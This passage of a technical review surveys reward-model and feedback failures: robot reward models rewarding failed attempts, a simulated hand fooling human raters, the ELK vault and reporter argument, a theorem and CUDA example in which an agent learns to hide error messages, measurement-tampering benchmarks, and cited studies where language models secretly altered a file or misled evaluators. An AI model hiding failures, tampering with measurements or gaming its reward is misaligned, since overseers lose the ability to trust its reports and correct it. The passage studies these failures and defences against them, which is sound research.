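| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82.0% | 70.7% | 96.0% |

The reward model scored 83.3% before the swap and 16.7% after it, which means the model then mostly preferred the smaller cube because it had the right color. In another experiment, the background color indicated which attempt was preferred. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds for two pushing tasks, training on comparisons alone gave 23.3% and 11.3%, and the less strict version of ReCouPLe gave 79.3% and 90.0%. The gains were less uniform with simulator state. With four tasks, the stricter version was slightly worse than all the alternatives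 at pulling the larger cube.

The experiment also separates the effect of the number of labels from the effect of their kind. Hwang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. Methods that didn't use the reasons the way ReCouPLe does improved only marginally, while ReCouPLe reached 91.3% on the picking task. With reasons for just a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe reached 78.3%.

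The network that produces $\phi$ has to learn what lies along $u$, and nothing ties that direction to size in advance, not even the words "the cube is larger". If the red cube had been larger in every task, the network could have put redness along $u$ and satisfied every part of the training objective. The tasks rule this out because the larger cube was red when the robot picked or pulled and blue when it placed or pushed. The same reason applies in all four tasks, so size is the simplest feature that fits it. This probably also explains why the results with images were so much better with four tasks than with two, though both sets included tasks with opposite colors.

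The reasons therefore seem to work by indicating that several tasks share a concept, which the network then has to find. This is useful, but it relies on tasks in which the concept and what usually accompanies it occur separately. The vault's owner could give the reason "the diamond is still there" for a thousand episodes, and a network that had never seen a diamond and its picture separately could still attach those words to the picture.

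In any single task, one comparison between a large blue cube and a small red one would separate size from color. Everyone can see which cube is larger, so the errors are ordinary by the label test. People's reasons for their preferences can reduce the need to find or stage such comparisons, though those reasons may not always be reliable. Hwang and colleagues generated the reasons automatically and worked only in simulation.

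### High similarity for the wrong behavior

Embedding rewards use no task labels, so which behavior earns reward depends on what the embedding already treats as similar. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested this with vision-language models (VLMs), networks trained on images or video together with text. They started with recordings that matched their instructions, then played some recordings backwards and put "do not" in front of some instructions. They also joined two recordings and their two instructions, then reversed the order of either the recordings or the instructions, or removed one of them. After these changes, the recordings no longer matched the instructions, but the similarity scores remained high.

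A false positive is a reward for behavior that doesn't carry out the instruction, and a false negative is a missing reward for behavior that does. Huang and colleagues used similarity scores from vision-language models (VLMs) to reward agents in three games where the ordinary reward is very rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to fetch a key and leave a room, it received false positives even for falling off cliffs. The study tested two VLM rewards, and in all three games agents trained with either one scored no better than an agent with only the game's reward. On a navigation task, for example, they scored 12.4 and 19.4, while the agent with only the game's reward scored 24.9 and one that got a bonus for exploring scored 55.5.

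To compare the damage done by false positives and false negatives, Huang and colleagues built an artificial reward that was correct everywhere and then corrupted it. Removing some of the correct rewards did less harm than adding small rewards of 0.1 where there should have been none. They explain this by treating the reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. Suppose reward is worth 1% less for each step of delay. The position of an agent 100 steps from the goal is then worth $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If the VLM wrongly marks an instruction as complete, so that the goal seems only 50 steps away, the estimate rises to about 0.61, and the agent is drawn to a place that is worse than it looks. Underestimates leave the agent without guidance but don't attract it to the wrong places. Huang and colleagues also prove that false positives can raise an upper bound on how far the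 agent falls short of the best policy, and that false negatives don't.

The experiment is less decisive than the theory because the two corruptions weren't equally large. Removing a fifth of the correct rewards affects only a few places, while adding false rewards to a fifth of the map affects many. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the effect.

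Their remedy, BiMI, leaves the VLM alone and makes the reward more cautious. For an instruction $l$ and a recording $\tau$, it pays

$$r(\tau, l) = \max\left(\mathbf{1}\{\text{sim}(\tau, l) \ge \hat{q}\} - p(l),\ 0\right)$$

only once. The threshold $\hat{q}$ comes from examples that really do match, and $p(l)$ is how often the previous version of the agent triggered the reward. An instruction that seems to be fulfilled all the time therefore pays little. One of the VLM agents improved from 12.4 to 37.5 on the navigation task with this change, but fell from 9.4 to 8.0 in a survival game. Combining the cautious reward with the exploration bonus worked better than the bonus alone in two of the three games.

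BiMI doesn't give the reward any new information, so these results can't show whether labels would fix the underlying errors. Some of the errors look ordinary, because people can easily label a recording in which the agent does the opposite of what it was told. Errors in the order of steps are harder to fix, because one of the two rewards uses only the current video frame. An agent that maintains a machine before switching it off may end up with the same final frame as one that does both in the right order. More labels wouldn't help there, and engineers would have to give the reward the earlier frames, just as the feeding robot's reward needed information about the food.

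### Robot rewards that mistake progress for success

Several groups have built reward models that watch a video of any robot, read an instruction and score the attempt. Most of the available videos show successful demonstrations. One such model, ReWind, learns from them by minimizing

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\left(r_t - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \left(r_t^-\right)^2\right]$$

where $r_t$ is its score at step $t$ of a successful video and $r_t^-$ is its score for an artificially altered version. The target for a successful video is just the fraction of the time that has passed. In an expert's video, this is a reasonable measure of progress, because experts rarely knock anything over on the way. A common test of these models has the same weakness, since it checks whether the scores rise in the right order over an expert's video.

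*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with people's judgments of real robots. Besides ReWind, it tested GVL, which prompts the general-purpose model GPT-5 for scores, and Dopamine, a VLM trained to score robot videos. On pick-and-place tasks, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts the same way as the human evaluator, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

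The models missed failures that happened during apparent progress. In one video, a robot was supposed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three models gave the robot high scores. In another, nuts spilled outside the plate while two of the models' scores kept rising.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) found even simpler mistakes. It tested 22 models, the newest from December 2025, on 2,831 human-checked videos. Each model scored the robot's attempt in a video from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, was off by 0.91 points on average. It gave 5 to a robot that had failed to open a drawer and 2 to one that had opened it. It also gave 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged.

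When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe the first video, it correctly identified the box, the handle and the other objects. But its description also included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which hadn't happened. They suspect that the model filled in the usual course of events from partial evidence. If so, the score depended on what normally happens after a gripper approaches a handle.

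These errors matter for training. Lee and colleagues had a robot arm practice two tasks with different sources of reward, then measured its success in 20 attempts at each task.

| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward 8B is their own model, which they trained on failures as well as successes.

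### What changes when the models see failures?

Collecting real failures is expensive and can break things, so Lee and colleagues made failure examples from videos of successes. One method pairs a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a partial success at "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure at "clean the pot". The other method cuts the video short but keeps its original instruction. They combined these examples with real failures from RoboArena, a collection of human-scored robot trials from several sites.

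The smaller of their two models had an average error of 0.85 points after training on all of this. Without the shortened videos, the error was 1.08. Without either kind of artificial failure, it was 1.45, which is worse than the same model's 1.03 before any of this training. The model probably got worse because every training video from outside RoboArena then had a score of 5, so it could learn to give high scores to any robot or room that didn't look like RoboArena's. On RoboArena's own videos, where the training data had always included failures, the error was about 0.80 in all three versions.

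Changing the instruction for the same video removes this shortcut, because the correct score changes even though the robot and the room stay the same. The large improvement is good evidence that most of the added error was ordinary generalization error.

Tian and colleagues reached a similar result without retraining, by giving GVL examples of failures with each request for a score. Written descriptions of what can go wrong hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing, but not on tool use. Accuracy on tool use and pouring improved by about 10% when they also included scores for each moment of a failed attempt. To get these scores, they asked GVL for ten sets and kept one that agreed with a person about which attempt was better. People therefore added little new information, and GVL must already have been able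 to produce better scores than it usually did.

World models can be overoptimistic for the same reason. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded robot actions in a video world model and compared the generated results with the real ones. After further training on expert demonstrations alone, the model predicted success in 11 of the 20 clips that had ended in failure. Training on the robot's own attempts as well reduced this to 1 of 20, although false predictions of failure rose slightly, from 2 to 4 of the 30 successful clips. A perfect reward head would still have rewarded the 11 false successes, so the correction in this case had to come from recordings of what happened rather than from better reward labels.

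Guo and colleagues' reward model had a similar bias. When it answered yes or no, it accepted 8 of 18 failed attempts. They reduced false positives by counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80%.

### Are the remaining errors of another kind?

Adding failures did not remove all the errors. RoboReward 8B was the most accurate of the 22 models but was still off by 0.67 points on average, and the robot that learned from it did worse than the one that learned from a person. Training also made some errors larger. For example, the error rose from 1.09 to 1.39 on one set of videos in which two robot arms handle a towel. None of Tian and colleagues' models initially ordered more than 62% of the tool-use pairs correctly, so GVL probably still got more than a quarter of them wrong after its 10% improvement.

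One possible explanation is that the models lack the necessary information. Cameras don't record force or touch, which people use to tell whether a grip is slipping. Tian and colleagues reply that human evaluators judge these attempts accurately without such signals. This is a good reply for the spilled nuts and the knocked bowl, which are plainly visible in the videos. It is weaker for subtle differences in quality if the evaluators watched the robot in person and saw something the cameras missed.

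People may also disagree about which attempt is better, such as when one wipes a whiteboard faster and another wipes it more gently, but Tian and colleagues treat the evaluator's scores as correct. Having several informed people rank the same attempts would show how much of the remaining disagreement is between people and how much is between people and models. If people still disagreed after agreeing on all the facts, a reward model would have no settled answer to learn in those cases.

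Neither explanation has much direct support yet. Most of the documented mistakes concern facts that a viewer can check, such as whether a drawer is open, and the models improved wherever researchers gave them examples of failure in a suitable form. The simplest interpretation is that the models need more varied examples of failure and perhaps better perception of small, brief events.

But the RoboReward benchmark could not easily have revealed an error its labelers shared. An automatic check rejected videos that didn't show the details needed to judge success, and a person then discarded any example whose score the video didn't justify. If a robot had put a convincing copy of the monkey on the towel, the example would have either been discarded or entered the benchmark with a score of 5.

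## What if the people who label outcomes cannot see the difference?

In 2017, people training a simulated robot hand rewarded it for grasps it had not made. They used the method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in which people choose between pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and the agent trains on a reward learned from those choices. According to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences*, the robot was supposed to grasp an object but put its hand between the object and the camera instead. This looked like a grasp on video, so evaluators approved of it and the agent kept doing it.

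More labels from the same camera would only have reinforced the behavior. OpenAI could fix the problem only after someone noticed that the hand was empty. It then added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, and this worked. By the label test, the lines turned an ontology mismatch into an ordinary generalization error.

### The SmartVault argument

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues ask what happens when nobody notices the difference. In their example, the SmartVault, a predictor has to infer what is happening in the vault before it can generate a video. They attach a second output, the reporter, which uses the same internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

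People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine collecting the training data while a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They would hope the reporter also answers correctly when a stronger AI carries out plans nobody can follow.

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $v$ the planned actions and the video, and $y$ the answer a person gives. The direct translator answers from $z$, while the human simulator answers from $v$, as a person would. In a simplified version, training looks for the reporter $R$ that disagrees with people least often:

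$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{R_i \neq y_i\}$$

If people answer all $N$ questions correctly, both reporters have zero loss, so the data favors neither. If people make mistakes, the human simulator copies them and still has zero loss, while the translator's correct answers to those questions count as errors. With 20 mistakes in 10,000 answers, the translator's loss is 0.002 and the simulator's is 0. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, which makes the translator look better than it would in practice.

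They then try to improve the labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and label the result. Say there are 100 software flaws in the camera, and the operator exploits number 9 while the observers check only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observers now gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates a very careful person who checks all 100 flaws gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics people don't know, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

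AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. But training a network to predict may take much less computing power than any process that leads people to understand the same things. The vault's AI could therefore still know more than anyone the assistants had taught, unless the assistants used far more computing power than it did.

As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. But that model might have no variable for a diamond or a robber, in which case they could use it to predict the video but not to label whether the diamond was there. This leads to the ontology identification problem.

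### Penalizing the human simulator

If labels can't separate the two reporters, differences in their internal workings might. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. That sounds simpler, so engineers could favor the translator by penalizing complexity during training.

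The counterexample is a very large predictor. The size of the human simulator depends only on the human model, but the translator may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, a fairly short procedure might be enough to count the people in a room. If it works with molecules, atoms or fields, the procedure gets longer, and at some point it could become more complex than a model of a person. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example isn't realistic and couldn't continue indefinitely, but they expect other mismatches to have the same effect.

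A penalty on computation time may work better, but only if the translator is faster than the human simulator. The simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the entire video, even to answer one question, while the translator can look up a result the predictor has already calculated. In a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, however, almost any question might require reading a great many of them. If imitating a person takes a fixed amount of work, a large enough predictor again makes translation the slower option.

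This counterexample is weaker because imitating a person well can require solving hard inference problems, and the translator may be able to reuse the predictor's solutions. The training data would need to contain the right kind of problems. An encrypted message, for example, wouldn't help because neither the predictor nor a person could read it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset that makes translation take less computation than imitation, and they left this for further research.

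In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal won a prize if it overcame all the counterexamples already published. The organizers then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

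Some contestants proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. A reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. A related proposal rewards answers that help a second AI with some task, but the reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

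Another proposal is to penalize abrupt changes in answers. In a series of thefts, a robber might put a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, taking half as long each time. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so the video no longer shows it being installed. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the thefts are nearly identical. The penalty seems to favor the translator, but only if the predictor's internal states are similar for similar events. A predictor that stores facts as sentences could represent very different events with states that differ only by the word "not".

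Several contestants proposed limiting how much of the predictor's calculation a reporter may read, since the translator doesn't need the finished video. This can fail because what people will believe may be settled before the truth is. Suppose a robber first hacks the camera, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the hack succeeds, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that reads as little as possible can stop there and answer "safe".

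Most of these counterexamples work only if imitating a person is simpler or faster than translating. No one showed that this holds for any existing network, and the method didn't require it, because the organizers rejected any proposal that failed in a situation they found plausible. The results therefore give little indication of how often a trained reporter would be a human simulator. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at about 50%.

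### When hiding a failure pays

The SmartVault argument is informal. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a related result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general name for training on comparisons like those of the robot clips. They assume that a person sees only an observation $O(s)$ of what happened, $s$, and forms a belief $B$ about the rest. The person then judges the episode by its expected value under that belief,

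$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

where $G$ is the true value. If the same events always produce the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$. It therefore chooses a policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, when it should maximize the true average, $J(\pi)$.

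The person can err in either direction, by

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Let $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ be the averages of these errors under a policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if both $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher, meaning that people overestimate it more and it looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if both $\bar{E}^-$ and $J$ are lower, meaning that it reduces people's underestimation but does worse as a result.

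Let $\pi^*$ be a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ a policy that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but isn't truly optimal. The theorem states that $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. To see why, note that for any policy

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, the left-hand side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. The right-hand side must be larger too, so $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has either a higher $\bar{E}^+$ or a lower $\bar{E}^-$.

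Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software. It has already installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a failure hidden this way subtracts 1 more point. The evaluator reads only a log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent didn't try or it failed and hid the error.

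If the evaluator thinks a log with no visible error has a 10% chance of a hidden failure, that log seems worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$ points, while a log with a visible error is worth $-4$.

If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the agent's options compare as follows:

| Option | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
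| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Don't install CUDA | 1.0 | 0.4 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. Showing the error is the better choice only if the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6. In general, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$, where $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding.

A suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. If the installation has a 20% chance of success, the agent shouldn't try, because skipping it is worth 1 point and trying openly is worth $-1$. But an evaluator who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90% values a silent log at $-4.4$, so the agent learns to attempt the installation anyway to have something to show, which is called overjustification.

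The evaluator's estimate of 10% might have been reasonable before training. Once the agent always hides its errors, every silent log is the result of a hidden failure, but the model keeps the evaluator's estimate at 10%. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly which policy the agent was following would give feedback that led to the right policy. In practice, evaluators would have to keep revising their estimates as the agent changed.

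### Modeling what the evaluator believes

If engineers know what evaluators believe, they can correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four versions of their software examples. Standard RLHF never chose the best policy, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs chose it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had not fully determined the reward.

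In the remaining version, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have suppressed an error, so we can't tell from the feedback how much the evaluator values each kind of success. Even if we know someone's beliefs perfectly, we can't infer preferences that don't affect their feedback.

Specifying a belief about every possible history is infeasible outside such small examples. Lang and Forré instead describe beliefs by the features a person thinks are present, and the ambiguity formula used for the vault is based on this approach. If engineers know that the evaluator believes the robot hand is holding the ball, they can attribute the approval to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

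In another of their examples, an evaluator of code never detects a vulnerability, so the feedback is equally consistent with a reward that favors vulnerabilities and one that penalizes them. As with the jeweler's inspection, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator notices the vulnerability in one program, even if the evaluator still misses the vulnerability in another.

Prior knowledge can also help. Lang and Forré built a two-by-two grid, inspired by the robot hand, in which a hand has to press a button. The evaluator sees the scene only from below, so some arrangements look the same as their mirror images. A reward that favors pressing in one arrangement and penalizes it in the mirror image would produce the same feedback as the true reward. If engineers assume that the evaluator doesn't care about orientation and that only pressing can earn reward, feedback on three observations is enough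 to identify the true reward.

These examples start with a list of the evaluator's features, which nobody has for a real person. Lang and Forré propose using a large pretrained network in place of the list. Let $\hat{\lambda}(\xi)$ be the network's internal representation of what really happened in episode $\xi$, and $\hat{\epsilon}(o)$ a representation of what a person would believe after seeing observation $o$. Engineers would fit a set of weights $R$ to the person's feedback and then use the same weights to score the real events:

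$$\langle \hat{\epsilon}(o), R \rangle = \text{feedback on } o, \qquad \text{reward}(\xi) = \langle \hat{\lambda}(\xi), R \rangle$$

For this to work, there must be a linear map $\Psi$ that turns the network's representation into the person's features, both for what happened and for what the person believes:

$$\Psi(\hat{\lambda}(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi), \qquad \Psi(\hat{\epsilon}(o)) = \epsilon(o)$$

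where $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ are the person's true and believed features. Nobody has to find $\Psi$, since it only has to exist. The observations must also be varied enough that the person sometimes recognizes every kind of problem that can occur.

A linear map from the AI's ontology to the human one is a strong assumption. Lang and Forré support it with research that found that language models represent many human concepts linearly. The assumption excludes the cases that worried Christiano and colleagues, where translation is very complicated or the model has discarded the concept. The proposal is therefore better suited to problems caused by an evaluator's limited view than to those caused by an AI's unfamiliar concepts.

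The belief representation $\hat{\epsilon}$ is even harder to obtain, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of the proposal. When the evaluator is only missing information, they suggest giving the network the same restricted view. Otherwise, engineers might prompt the network to think like a typical evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in training. Prompting might change the network's output without changing its internal representations. Lang and Forré did not test any of this.

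### Detecting tampering with measurements

Another approach is to look for signs that something has interfered with the measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for this purpose. Each case comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a small "trusted" set, the measurements are always right. In a larger "untrusted" set, some cases are fakes, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. The training data don't show which cases are fake.

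In the best-known dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the measurements are the maximum shine and maximum hardness of its items and its printed description. In one fake, the program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock in its place, and overwrites the functions that report shine and contents.

Roger and colleagues trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, then tried to separate real successes from fakes. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake, so guessing gives 0.5. The table uses the same kind of score to show how well the models predicted whether all the measurements would be positive.

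| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Predicting the measurements | Detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The list still contains the diamond | Shine, hardness and description | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | An AI in a story really meets its profit target | Three checks by an auditor | 0.91 | The best method was far from perfect |
| Text | A certain editing rule applies to a text | Three questions about the edited text | 0.75 | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of training on true labels |
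| Code | A program is correct | Test cases | 0.80 | No method clearly beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how much room for improvement remained on the diamond dataset. They write in one place that the four methods performed close to training on true labels, and in another that none did.

One method, which closely resembles the reporter head, freezes the model that predicts the measurements and trains a probe only on the trusted cases. On the stories, it scored significantly below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes. A pure human simulator would have scored about 0.5, because it gives the same answer for both. The probe had evidently learned something else that happened to favor the fakes. Training only on easy cases can therefore fail in more ways than the two-reporter argument suggests.

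The method that did best on the stories and the text relies on examples of failed tampering. If the bank's website shows a profit but a call to the bank doesn't confirm it, people can tell that something is wrong without knowing the truth. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish such contradictory cases from consistent ones, then used it on cases where all the measurements were positive. The hope is that successful and failed tampering look similar inside the model.

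This is one of their reasons for thinking that tampering is easier to detect than arbitrary knowledge is to elicit. Failed attempts at tampering can leave evidence, whereas most facts in a model don't come with several measurements that can contradict each other. The results partly fit this argument, since the text and code datasets contain no strong evidence of failed tampering and the methods did worse on them. But the models also predicted the measurements less accurately on those datasets, which could explain the difference.

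The datasets are also easier than the real problem, because Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into them and no AI had any incentive to avoid detection. An AI that learned to tamper only when it was sure to succeed would leave few contradictions to learn from.

In later experiments, trained models themselves misled their evaluators. Lang and Forré describe a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which a language model secretly altered a file so that a simulated evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. In another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, similar models misled people who had too little time or expertise to judge the models' answers and programs. These studies show that feedback from poorly informed evaluators can produce misleading behavior in language models, but they don't test whether the detection methods would have caught it.

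### Which failures would better sensors or labelers fix?

Better information would have prevented all the observed failures above. Adding white lines was enough to fix the robot hand failure. An evaluator who opened the altered file would have seen the change, and people with more time or expertise would have caught more of the wrong answers. The constructed CUDA example is just as easy to solve by trying to run CUDA.

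Additional sensors help less when the AI can tamper with them too. The fakes in the diamond programs falsify three measurements at once, and a fourth would help only if the tampering didn't cover it. Christiano and colleagues favor many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. They worry that sufficiently sophisticated plans could defeat the sensors, and that the owner would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

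"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an attack that relies on unknown physics. A jeweler who opened the vault afterward could see that the diamond was gone without knowing how the theft worked. The owner could therefore have a jeweler inspect the vault after a sample of plans and train the reporter on the results. This wouldn't work if the attack also fooled the inspection, or if the harm were too serious to allow trial runs. Even if the inspections were accurate, the reporter might only learn to predict what a jeweler would conclude, which is the same problem with a better-informed person.

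The remaining failures are therefore those that would fool the best inspection people can carry out, and those in which people need an answer before any inspection is possible. All the examples of these in the work above are constructed. The lack of naturally occurring examples is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because people can document a deception only after someone has detected it.

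Experimenters can partly avoid this limitation by knowing the truth and withholding it from the training process, as Roger and colleagues did. But they wrote the 76 templates for the harder diamond programs by hand, so the templates contain only tricks that a person could think of and understand.

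## What happens when a planner or policy searches for high reward?

A planner keeps the plan that scores best, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the system overestimates it. Once the planner has found a good plan, further search mostly finds overestimated ones.

The overestimate can come from the world model or from the reward. In model exploitation, the world model mispredicts what the plan will do. In reward hacking, the plan earns a high learned reward but does worse on the intended reward.

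### Why does search favor overestimated plans?

Many planners minimize a predicted cost, such as the distance from a goal image, which amounts to maximizing a reward. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$$

where $c_{\text{real}}(a)$ is the cost of what the plan would really bring about and $\epsilon(a)$ is the world model's error. A planner that looks for the lowest $c$ favors plans with a low real cost, but it also favors plans with a negative error.

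Suppose one plan guards the vault well and has a real cost of 0.2, which the model predicts exactly. Every other plan has a real cost of 1, and the model's errors about these plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. A bad plan looks better than the good one only if its error is below $-0.8$, which has a probability of about 0.0007. A planner that compares the good plan with 100 bad ones has about a 7% chance of choosing a bad one. With 9,000 bad plans, the chance is over 99%, even though the model is just as accurate.

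Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If $N$ plans are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest-scoring plan is overestimated by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. This is only a rough guide for real planners, because they choose each batch of candidates based on the previous one.

Some planners don't sample plans but adjust a single plan step by step in whatever direction lowers its predicted cost. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, define a model's optimism about a plan, $o(a)$, as the true cost minus the predicted cost. The direction of each adjustment is then

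$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla o(a)$$

The first term improves the plan, and the second makes the model's predictions about it more optimistic. Liu and colleagues measured both effects in AntMaze, where a simulated robot navigates a maze. Across 720 saved starting situations, the first 10 adjustments reduced the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments, the true error was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The optimism in the predictions had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

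The same model could still compare plans that no one had optimized against it. When Liu and colleagues gave it eight recorded action sequences, it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When all eight plans came from the step-by-step search, it picked the best one 12% of the time. A model can therefore beat guessing on recorded plans but fail to do so on the plans that a search produces. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a related result. A planner's shortfall is limited by the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers, and the average prediction error on recordings doesn't measure that gap.

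### A longer search can lose a good plan

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tests how often this happens in publicly released world models. Its main planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the final distribution as its plan. Researchers normally execute only this final plan, but Tian and colleagues executed the plan from every round.

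In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. With DINO-WM as the world model, the planner's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost rose after round 11. On Cube, the success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64, and on Two-Room it fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that the plan will reach the goal but it doesn't. The name comes from adversarial examples, the altered images that fool a classifier. They take the problems that a planner solves in at least one round and define its *adversarial rate* as the share of these that its final plan fails to solve. The table gives this rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. MPPI, the second method, is another widely used way of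 sampling plans. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| World model | Task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 52% | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | 0% | – |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 0% | – |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 14% | 32% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | 6% | – |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | 47% | – |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | 16% | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | 8% | – |
| LeWorldModel | Two-Room | 7% | 7% |

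Seven of the thirteen planners lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The losses vary as much between tasks as between models.

Tian and colleagues tested whether several scores could detect adversarial plans before they were executed. They measured how often a random failing plan got a more suspicious score than a random successful one, so guessing would give 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training data, a standard test for unusual inputs, scored 0.47 and 0.46. The distance test failed because the model predicts an ordinary future for a plan that won't work. Other tests for unusual predictions reached at most 0.63.

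Some of the adversarial plans on Wall used actions larger than the range in the training data. Limiting actions to that range raised success on Wall to 0.52, but lowered it on Cube and Two-Room. On Cube, only 3% of the actions had been out of range, so the failures there came from combinations of in-range actions that the model mispredicted.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

A plan, unlike an adversarial image, includes a list of actions, which should agree with the future the model predicts. Tian and colleagues test this agreement with a *round-trip check*. They train a small network, $g$, on real recordings to infer the agent's action from two consecutive latent states. During planning, they apply $g$ to the predicted states and compare the inferred actions with the planned ones.

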